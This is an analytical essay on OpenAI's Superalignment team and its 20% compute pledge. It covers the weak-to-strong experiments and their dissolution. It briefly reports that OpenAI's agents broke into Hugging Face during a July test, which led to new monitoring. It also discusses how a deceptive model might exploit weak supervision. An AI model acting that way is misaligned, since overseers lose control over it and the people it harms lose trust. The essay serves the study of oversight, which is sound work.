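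OpenAI published no schedule for handing over the compute, and it pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than to the team. Leike told Wiblin that another group might scale up the team's methods and use much of the compute. This is a reasonable way to organise research, but it makes the pledge harder to check, because an outsider would have to know which work across the company counted as superintelligence alignment. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work later told *Fortune* (2024) that the team never received the allocation.

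Filan asked why the figure was 20% and not 5% or 80%. Leike said it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that people might have questioned whether OpenAI could realistically commit much more and still train frontier models, which need a lot of compute. He said the team might need much less or much more than 20%, and still had a lot of work to do to find out how to use the compute wisely.

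Credibility therefore set both the minimum and maximum size of the pledge. The plan to turn compute into alignment research explains why OpenAI pledged computing capacity rather than, say, 200 jobs, but not how much it pledged.

One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than in alignment. Leike thought it was better to compare the pledge with other spending on alignment. He called it the largest single investment in alignment so far, and plausibly larger than all the others combined. His comparison is the right one if alignment research needs some absolute amount of compute to make progress. But the listener's comparison is more useful for assessing the case for urgency, which was that capabilities might advance faster than alignment.

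### The reception

Many people who worried about AI welcomed the pledge but doubted the plan. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a paragraph-by-paragraph review of the announcement, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the pledge a "real and meaningful commitment" and gave top marks to OpenAI's description of the problem. He also noted that compute secured to date is not the same as future compute. He didn't mind the four-year deadline, because even if the work took six years, it might have taken seven with a less ambitious goal.

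He objected to the automated researcher. An AI that can do alignment research at a human level can probably do most other research, including research that makes AI more capable. Such an AI would be AGI or close to it, so the first step of the plan would already require aligning an AGI. He also feared that if each generation of AI aligned the next, errors would accumulate as in a game of telephone.

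Leike answered in the comments that the team wouldn't work on making models better at research, because others would do that anyway. Its job was to be ready to align the first model that could do research. He compared the plan to writing the first compiler, the program that translates code for a machine. A programmer writes a minimal compiler by hand and uses it to build a better one, and nobody considers that circular. As for the game of telephone, he argued that if people retrain the system from scratch using a better method suggested by a model, they inherit the model's idea but not its flaws.

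This answers the charge of circularity only if people can recognise a bad idea. Leike believed that judging research is much easier than doing it. Mowshowitz had already argued that even if 99% of judgments are easy, a deceptive system would do its damage in the other 1%. Neither had much evidence, since no model at the time could do the research.

Leike also argued to Filan that if automation benefits alignment and capability research equally, alignment gains more because far fewer people work on it. But automated researchers run on compute, and a company that expects them to be decisive can assign most of them to capability research. OpenAI's pledge did guarantee alignment a share of compute, but that share was fixed.

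Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, summed up the plan as building AGI in four years and then telling it to solve alignment. Leike responded that alignment isn't all or nothing, and that a human-level system needs much less of it than a superintelligence. Leahy conceded that this was a sensible point, but asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was no more than human-level. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea of a deadline. He argued that engineers never "solved" the safety of jet engines, but kept refining them. That is a fair description of most engineering, but it is unlikely to reassure people who think the first serious AI failure could leave no chance to fix the problem.

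Others asked how much the pledge revealed about OpenAI's motives. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that models which follow instructions better are easier to sell, so a company might fund this work for profit. Leike said some of the work, such as scalable oversight, would be commercially useful, but probably not most of it.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted OpenAI to commit to abandoning capability research if it hadn't solved alignment within four years. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur, called this the "obvious sane thing" to add, although he had praised OpenAI for setting a standard it could be accused of missing. Later that month he argued for a pause in an opinion piece for The Information, "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead".

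In May, OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had written that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. That is a stronger argument against expecting everyone to stop than against one company promising to halt on a stated condition, and it doesn't apply to the limit on capability growth that they had suggested earlier in the same piece. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had strongly implied a promise to stop, since a company with a team for aligning superintelligence presumably wouldn't build it before the team claimed success. He added that if OpenAI built it anyway, the company would probably have fooled itself into thinking that the team had succeeded, and that a binding promise might make such self-deception more likely.

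### Two different odds

In July 2023, traders on Manifold put the chance that the project would succeed within four years at about 15%. When Filan mentioned this, Leike put his own estimate at 85%, up from perhaps 60% a year earlier. As he pointed out, he was answering a different question, which was whether some version of the plan would succeed at aligning superintelligence, with no time limit.

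Both numbers could be right. If success within four years counts as a version of the plan working, they imply that

$$P(\text{by July 2027} \mid \text{the plan works}) = \frac{0.15}{0.85} \approx 0.18.$$

Someone who accepted both numbers would think that the plan would probably work but that, if it did, there was an 82% chance it would take longer than OpenAI had allowed. Neither number measures whether the plan would work before superintelligence arrives, which is the important question for safety. A solution in 2032 would be in time if superintelligence came in 2040 but too late if it came in 2029.

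The market would settle on the team's own verdict, so it would count a success even if the team wrongly believed it had succeeded. Mowshowitz bet against success and described this as partly a compliment, because he was betting that the team wouldn't fool itself. Another Manifold market, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?*, would settle as "no" if the team dissolved before announcing a breakthrough, and it settled that way in May 2024.

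In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that collects probability estimates, gave OpenAI a 1% chance of declaring the problem solved by the end of June 2027.

### Aschenbrenner's derivation

The announcement gave no argument for its superintelligence timeline. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the only contributor OpenAI named besides the two authors, published one in his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after he had left the company.

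Aschenbrenner began with the progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of roughly three), and that better algorithms added about as much again. Together they multiply "effective compute" by ten each year, or by 10,000 in four years. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing limits on how a model can use its abilities, for instance by turning a chatbot into an agent that uses tools and works on long tasks. He expected these trends to produce another jump of similar size by 2027, making it "strikingly plausible" that models could by then do the work of an AI researcher.

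The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument is recursive self-improvement. Companies could run hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers and compress ten years of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would bring superintelligence by the end of the decade. In the chapter *Superalignment*, he repeated OpenAI's premise that RLHF will break down as systems get smarter.

Aschenbrenner included the algorithmic progress that Anthropic had left out of its 2023 footnote, but like Anthropic he relied on intuition to get from compute to the ability to do a job. The step to superintelligence is even more speculative, because automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of compute for their experiments. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this bottleneck but could only argue that they would find ways around most of it. The essays also can't show what Leike and Sutskever had in mind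 in July 2023.

If Aschenbrenner was right, Leike's schedule was very tight. It called for a mostly finished automated alignment researcher by mid-2026, but models capable of research might not arrive until around 2027. Superintelligence could then follow within about a year, and Leike had allowed only that long for the final stage.

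## The Superalignment team's work and dissolution, July 2023 to May 2024

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. The team had existed for ten months of a planned four years. In that time, it developed an experimental method that other groups later studied, and OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme alongside the team's work. People who worked with the team said it received far less compute than OpenAI had pledged.

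### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team planned to align an AI researcher that might already be better than its human supervisors at some of the work they had to check. No such system existed in 2023, so the team studied a substitute. In the team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and trained a much larger model on its answers. Leike, Sutskever and Aschenbrenner were among the co-authors.

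The researchers trained the small model on the correct answers to a task. They then had it answer new questions and trained a large model, the student, on its answers, many of which were wrong. For comparison, they trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers. That copy's score is the ceiling, the best the large model can do.

Burns and colleagues hoped the student would outperform its supervisor rather than copy its mistakes, because a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training on text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also has some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. In that case, the supervisor only has to indicate which of the student's existing skills to use, rather than teach it a new one.

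Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reached the ceiling. In a side experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which identified 56.6% of pictures correctly. The student was a classifier built on a newer vision model called DINO. It scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's answers and 74.9% when trained on the correct ones, so

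$$\text{PGR} = \frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 0.42.$$

A weaker version of DINO had a higher PGR, about 0.58, although it scored only 60.7% as the student. Its ceiling was 63.7%, so there was less to recover. A high PGR therefore means that weak supervision brought out most of what the student could do, not that the student is good at the task.

### Results by type of task

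The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose original training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, so the gap between supervisor and student could be very large. Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task: answering yes-or-no questions adapted from 22 language benchmarks, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions in RLHF to train the chatbot.

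| Task | PGR from simply training on weak answers | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, by rewarding confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the smallest supervisors, above 40% in some cases where the gap was small | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the training along in steps |
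| Reward modelling | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | Some 10 to 20 points higher after extra training on the text of the conversations |

The student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, which wasn't obvious in advance. With the best method, GPT-4 trained by a model at about the level of GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5 on the language tasks. But the results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to how companies align their products. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. The paper thus gave some support to OpenAI's premise that human supervision would not be enough, but its methods were far from being able to replace that supervision.

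The method that did so well on the language tasks changes what the student has to match during training. Its training penalty is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(\text{student},\ \text{weak answer}) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\text{student},\ \text{own best guess}),$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, measures how far the student's prediction is from its target. For the largest students, *α* rose to 0.75 early in training, so three quarters of the weight was on the student's own best guess. This lets a student overrule its supervisor when it is confident. The method also set the cut-off between yes and no so that half the answers in each batch came out as yes, which made sense because the researchers had balanced the datasets. Burns and colleagues said that this is practical only when a task has a small number of possible answers.

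Rewarding a model for sticking to its own view is also safe only if that view is honest. Burns and colleagues listed this among the assumptions of their larger plan. They expected that a model immediately after its original training would be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive its supervisors. If that is wrong, rewarding a deceptive model for sticking to its view could make it harder to correct.

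### Why the experiment may be too optimistic

The experiments by Burns and colleagues tested how accurately a model answered questions, and none of the stronger models acted to evade control. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, therefore overstates the result by describing the paper as successfully getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept that they did not recommend using, and said that none worked consistently across all the tasks.

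They also named two reasons a superhuman model might do worse than their student models. One is that it may be much better at imitating its supervisor. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing can probably predict what a human supervisor would say, mistakes included, and give that answer instead of the best one. The larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than the smaller ones did, which suggests that imitation was difficult for them.

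Burns and colleagues tested what happens when imitation is easy by adding the supervisor's answer to the text of each question. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence method. The test was deliberately extreme, but it means the good results depended on the kind of mistakes the supervisor made and how easily the student could copy them.

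The other difference is that GPT-4's training text includes human answers to similar questions, so it probably contained good examples of many of these tasks. No such examples exist for superhuman work. The image experiment is somewhat reassuring on this point, because DINO was trained without labelled pictures before it was given AlexNet's answers, and it still recovered a good part of the gap.

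The plan also relied on an assumption by Burns and colleagues that moderately superhuman models would exist for long enough before superintelligence to finish the alignment work. They suggested that humans might need to supervise models at most four orders of magnitude ahead of them in effective compute. Aschenbrenner later forecast ten years of algorithmic progress, or about five orders of magnitude, in a year or less. At that rate, models could pass through all four orders of magnitude in under a year.

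In July 2023, OpenAI promised evidence that would convince the machine learning community that the problem of aligning superintelligence was solved. In December, Burns and colleagues wrote that they could not fully say what would convince even them of this.

### What later work found

Other researchers have since tested the method under harder conditions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the supervisor had to label images that were blurred or otherwise damaged, unlike those it had trained on. In 11 of 19 cases the student did worse than its weak supervisor, which had hardly ever happened in OpenAI's experiments. Humans supervising a superintelligence would face a similar shift, since they would be judging work unlike anything they had judged before.

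A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and warns that a student trained for too long will fit its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues had seen this in practice, when some students improved and then got worse within a single pass through the data. The 2025 paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. This fits the success of the confidence method, which encourages disagreement.

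Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* later combined the Superalignment team's experiment with its larger plan. Two human researchers spent seven days on the same problem with small, publicly available models and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents then worked on it for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. They shared a forum and could use a server that scored their attempts.

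This is a real example of AI systems doing alignment research, which was only a hope in 2023. But according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then "vanished in production". The task also suited automation, because a computer could score every idea. It therefore hardly tests whether people could recognise bad research from an AI, which Leike and Mowshowitz had disagreed about.

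### The grants

On the day it released the paper, OpenAI announced a $10 million grant programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to universities, non-profits and individual researchers. It also offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment.

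University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) announced one of the programme's grants in November 2024, six months after OpenAI had disbanded the team, and put the acceptance rate below 2%. The grants could bring new people into the field, but their $10 million total was small next to OpenAI's compute pledge. The New Yorker later valued that pledge at potentially more than a billion dollars, which would make the grants about 1% of its value.

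### How much compute the team received

Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could apply for "flex" compute. According to his half-dozen sources, OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

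All of Kahn's sources said that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One added that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the amount. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and the remaining 14% to 17% in the fourth.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that, according to four people who worked on or closely with the team, it had received between 1% and 2% "of the company's compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*). OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the computing power it owned or had on order in July 2023, whereas the New Yorker's figure seems to be a share of what the company had while the team was working. Tech Brew's summary of the article compared the two as if they were shares of the same total.

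Measuring against current compute rather than the July 2023 total makes only a limited difference. For 2% of OpenAI's current compute to equal 20% of the July total, the company would have needed ten times the compute it had or had ordered in July 2023. For 2% to equal even 5% of that total, it would have needed two and a half times as much. Growth on that scale within ten months is unlikely, and Kahn's sources rule out anything near 20% of the July total.

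A researcher on the team told the New Yorker that most of the team's compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the 1% to 2% is a count of chips, the team's share of OpenAI's computing power was even smaller. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

Almost all these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications. Former staff might bear a grudge, but they also had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to take back the equity of people who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of OpenAI, thought the New Yorker article mostly fair but written to "make it look suspicious". The shortage is well supported, since Leike confirmed it publicly, but the exact percentage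 is less certain.

OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit a plan to provide most of the compute at the end, although the pledge can fairly be read as allowing that, with only 1% or 2% in the first year. According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

### From the board crisis to the dissolution

In November 2023, four months after the pledge, OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman the news. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in it, and Altman returned as chief executive within days. Sutskever lost his board seat.

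He remained an employee but, according to Kahn's sources, never came back to work. Some reports described him as leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said that he had no access to the team's work and played no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. When the weak-to-strong paper came out in December, he was listed as an author, but Gizmodo reported that his role at the company was still unclear. By then, Leike was running the team without him.

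Leike's relationship with Altman was also strained. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported Altman's plan to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a chip venture. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike wrote to ask him not to suggest falsely that the effort had approval. The New Yorker reported this exchange but did not connect it with the team's own compute. While Altman was seeking this money, the team was struggling to get any extra chips, although he had promised it a fifth of OpenAI's existing ones.

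Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike resigned within days and explained his reasons in a series of posts on 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report, published the same day, that OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

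Leike had expected about 30 people by the end of 2023, so the team came fairly close to its planned size. But OpenAI gave the team only a small fraction of the large-scale computing its plan depended on. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

### Explanations for the shortage

Most of Kahn's sources blamed the loss of Sutskever. They said he was the only person on the team with enough influence inside OpenAI to win arguments about compute, and five of them said the team's access to compute got worse after the board crisis. One source disagreed and said the problems had existed from the start.

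These accounts are partly compatible, since a shortage can exist from the start and then get worse. If Sutskever's absence was the main cause, OpenAI might have kept its pledge had he stayed. But if the shortage was there from the start, the company was failing to carry out the pledge even while its chief scientist was leading the team. OpenAI's quarterly allocations for 2023 would settle the question, but the company hasn't published them. Murati's reported remark supports the second explanation.

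Both explanations point to the same weakness in how OpenAI set up the pledge. The team had to compete with products and new models for compute in each quarter's budget, and the pledge had no schedule that the team could cite. Its share therefore depended on how well someone could argue for it, although the pledge had been useful mainly because it was supposed to make such arguments unnecessary.

OpenAI refused the team's requests for compute while the team's total was still far below the pledge. A young team may not yet have needed a fifth of the compute, and Leike himself had said in 2023 that the right amount might turn out to be much less than 20%, but that doesn't explain the refusals.

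### Leike's criticism and the company's reply

Leike wrote in his posts that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking point". He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research.

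Altman and Brockman thanked Leike for his work and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus much more on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

This approach is defensible because researchers who test real systems find out quickly whether they are wrong. OpenAI also said it had moved the alignment researchers into its broader research organisation, where they would presumably be closer to the people building the models. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in the move but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

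The case is weaker for the problem the team was created to solve. Testing each new model works if its faults show up in tests and the company has time to fix them before the next model. A company that works model by model may put off developing the methods it will need once people can no longer judge a system's behaviour.

### Whether the forecast had changed

OpenAI would have had a good reason to scale back the project if it no longer expected superintelligence soon, and its published wording did shift slightly. In July 2023, OpenAI said superintelligence could arrive "this decade". In December, its paper *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) said it could come "within the next ten years", and the grant announcement used almost the same words. Taken literally, this extended the outer limit to 2033, the same limit OpenAI had given in May 2023.

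It is hard to infer much from the new wording. OpenAI did not explain it, and in the paper it released the same day, Burns and colleagues wrote that a growing number of researchers found superhuman models this decade increasingly plausible. OpenAI had also never given its forecast a probability that it could revise.

Neither the two *Fortune* articles nor the New Yorker passages that Mowshowitz quotes attribute the shortage or the dissolution to a longer timeline. Leike wrote as he left that OpenAI was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI", which suggests he did not think there was more time. By June 2025 Altman was writing that "the takeoff has started".

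OpenAI therefore let the commitment lapse without publicly giving up the forecast it had used to justify the commitment. The company may still have believed the forecast, since a short timeline is also a reason to keep using chips to build better models. But the forecast alone wasn't enough to protect the team's compute.

The New Yorker's account suggests that the pledge also served to keep researchers at OpenAI. In early 2023 Altman had talked about endowing a prize, and only later argued for an in-house team, so the forecast hadn't determined the form of the commitment. Leike told the magazine that the team "was a pretty effective retention tool". If retention was a large part of the purpose, the pledge would have lost much of its value to OpenAI once the team's leaders had resigned, whatever the company thought about timelines. The forecast would still have mattered indirectly, because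 researchers who expected superintelligence within the decade were the most likely to leave a company that wasn't preparing for it.

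## What became of the 20% pledge and the 2027 deadline

Two months after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, five US senators asked about the pledge the company had made when it set up the team. The first of twelve questions in their letter of 22 July 2024, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources to research on AI safety". The senators also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what the real percentage was.

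The senators slightly misstated the pledge, which applied only to compute secured by July 2023 and only to superintelligence alignment, one part of AI safety. Leaving out the date makes the promise bigger than it was, and widening the purpose to AI safety in general makes it easier to keep.

### OpenAI's answer

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of the computing resources "we had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period. He wrote that OpenAI had "always intended" the compute for safety work throughout the company rather than for a single team. He said OpenAI continued to uphold it, but didn't say how much compute it had used or when it would provide the rest.

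Altman repeated the promise the next day in a post that NDTV (2024) reproduces. He wrote "as we said last july", but left out the word "secured", which enlarged the pledge to "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) and VentureBeat both reported the larger version, that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing resources.

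Kwon was right that the compute was never reserved for one team. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected "many teams to contribute". But the announcement also gives the senators' side some support, because at the top OpenAI introduced the team and the compute in a single sentence and promised the compute to "this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team's.

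But Kwon's account went further than saying several teams would share the work, because it also counted compute used to make ChatGPT harder to misuse toward the pledge. That compute wouldn't count under the text OpenAI published in 2023, which described the new team's work as "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, bias and economic disruption.

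The wider version of the pledge also no longer depends on the forecast. OpenAI had said it needed the compute because superintelligence could arrive this decade. A promise to support safety work in general needs no timeline, because a company should make its current products safe even if superintelligence is a century away.

Murati reportedly told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic, which is another reason to doubt the word "always". If other teams had been using the compute as planned, she could have told him that instead.

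### What a fifth could mean

Chips last for years, so "20% of the compute we've secured" could mean two quite different amounts. OpenAI might assign a fifth of the chips to safety for all four years. Or it might set aside a fifth of what all the chips can do in one year and use that amount over four years, which, if spread evenly, is 5% of the July 2023 stock's capacity each year.

The share of OpenAI's current compute would be smaller still, because the company keeps growing. If its total triples every year, starting from a first year equal to the July 2023 stock, the evenly spread budget is worth

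$$\frac{5\%}{3^{\,k-1}}$$

of the total in year *k*. That is 5% in the first year, then about 1.7%, 0.6% and 0.2%.

OpenAI's capacity did roughly triple each year, at least in electrical power. Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, gave it as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Computing power grew faster than that because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts her figures into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and estimates 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years.

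OpenAI has never said how much compute it had secured in July 2023, so the table uses its capacity at the end of that year instead. The table shows what share of its total compute OpenAI would have to devote to safety under each reading of the pledge.

| Reading of the pledge | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20% | 20% | 20% |
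| A fifth of the 2023 chips, for all four years | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| One budget, spread evenly | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| One budget, mostly in the last year (1% of the stock a year for three years, then 17%) | 1% | 0.3% | 0.06% |

The stand-in figure is probably too low, because Leike said that "secured" included chips on order, and some of those may have arrived after 2023. Even if the orders covered everything OpenAI was running by the end of 2024, a fifth of that would be 4.4% of its compute at the end of 2025.

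The first row shows Altman's version taken literally. At the end of 2025, OpenAI would have needed about 349,000 H100-equivalents for safety, nearly as many as the whole company had a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve customers and half for research and training. If safety work drew only on the research half, it would have used about 40% of that half. It's hard to believe that OpenAI did this without mentioning it, so Altman was more likely restating the 2023 pledge loosely.

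Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the effective price that Anthropic paid in 2024 at about $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price, 20,600 H100-equivalents (a fifth of the end-2023 capacity) would cost around $350 million a year, or $1.4 billion over four years. The single budget would be worth a quarter of that four-year total. The total is consistent with the New Yorker's estimate that the pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, which suggests that the magazine had something like the second row in mind.

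OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. A fifth of that is $10 billion, but OpenAI could have kept the fairly generous version of its promise in the second row for about 0.7% of the $50 billion.

OpenAI's compute orders have grown even faster than its running capacity. The company reported in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) that it had already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. If it had repeated the 2023 pledge that month, with the same definition of "secured", it would have had to commit more than 2 gigawatts to safety, which is more than it was running for all purposes at the end of 2025.

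A fixed amount of compute fits OpenAI's original reasoning badly. The company expected to need vast amounts once it had an automated alignment researcher, so the need would be greatest at the end of the four years. Experiments on frontier models also need more compute as the models grow. A pledge that shrinks to around 1% of the company's compute by its third year may still support good research, but it does little to protect alignment's share of compute from capability work.

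### Whether the reported figures fit any reading

Epoch AI's figures can be used to convert the 1% to 2% of current compute reported by the New Yorker into a share of the July 2023 stock. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily through 2024, it was about 1.6 times its end-2023 level when the company dissolved the team in May. The team was therefore getting at most 2% of that capacity, equivalent to about 3.3% of the stock.

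This is less than even the 5% a year that an evenly spread budget would require. The result doesn't depend much on Epoch AI's method. Epoch's higher estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024, based on the company's cloud spending, raises the team's share only to about 3.6%. If the July 2023 stock was larger than the stand-in, the shortfall was also larger.

Only a back-loaded schedule fits what the team received. Under the last row of the table, the team was due 1% of the stock in its first year and got more. On that schedule, OpenAI could claim that it isn't late until July 2027, so nobody could check the promise until it had almost expired. If OpenAI's capacity triples in 2026, the final instalment of 17% of the old stock will be only about 0.3% of the total.

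Kwon could still be right, because his version counts safety work anywhere in the company, while the New Yorker's figure covers one team. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much compute each kind of safety work used, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT and other matters (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state cites the 20% pledge and alleges that OpenAI allocated only 1% to 2%, on older and weaker chips. These details match the New Yorker's article of two months earlier, so they are probably not independent evidence. If the case gets far enough, the state could demand OpenAI's records, and the court may eventually establish how much OpenAI allocated.

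### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI's more recent statements about compute for safety are mostly too vague to compare with the pledge. In February 2026 it argued that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs "significant compute", and said that much of its own alignment effort goes into methods that can keep pace with capabilities. It didn't say what share of its compute goes to alignment.

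The occasion was a grant for outside researchers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the money went to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The grant is useful because OpenAI wants the fund to support ideas that would matter if today's main methods stop working, but it is about 0.015% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute that year.

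The non-profit that controls the company has promised far more, but for other purposes. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes a pledge of $1 billion over a year for health research and for reducing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. The pledge followed a $25 billion commitment to similar causes with no time frame.

OpenAI's published policies may still have included the old pledge in 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, has an entry from May 2026 titled *Superalignment Research Commitment*. The entry lists a statement by OpenAI that the company has dedicated a team and 20% of its computing resources to aligning AI far more capable than current models. The team had closed two years earlier, so if the tracker summarised OpenAI's page correctly, the page was out of date.

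A different 20% figure, easily confused with the pledge, appeared in August 2026. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI introduced closer monitoring of its most capable models, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* warns against reading this as 20% of OpenAI's chips or budget, although its headline says that AI companies now devote 20% of their resources to alignment.

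Monitoring could count towards Kwon's wider version of the pledge. A fifth of the 2023 chips was only 1.2% of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. If the monitored work used 6% of the company's compute, monitoring it at a 20% overhead would use another 1.2%. By 2026, OpenAI could therefore meet this version of the pledge without doing any new alignment research.

Even some of the monitoring could arguably count under the original text. According to Xataka, detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to AI agents for a closer look. OpenAI's 2023 plan included automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside a model. But the aim then was to find out how to build an aligned superintelligence, whereas most of the compute in a monitoring system goes into watching models that OpenAI already has.

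### The teams that followed

OpenAI moved the Superalignment staff into its wider research organisation, and no later team received a similar mandate or a published share of compute. People often mention the later closures of two other teams alongside Superalignment's, but those teams did different work.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, including the danger that a few companies would end up controlling most of the world's AI. Team member Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. She told the jury that OpenAI had become more focused on products while she was there, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team. Staff could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

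The report also says she learned at that time that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team. OpenAI had already dissolved that team in May, so either she or the reporter seems to have conflated two events.

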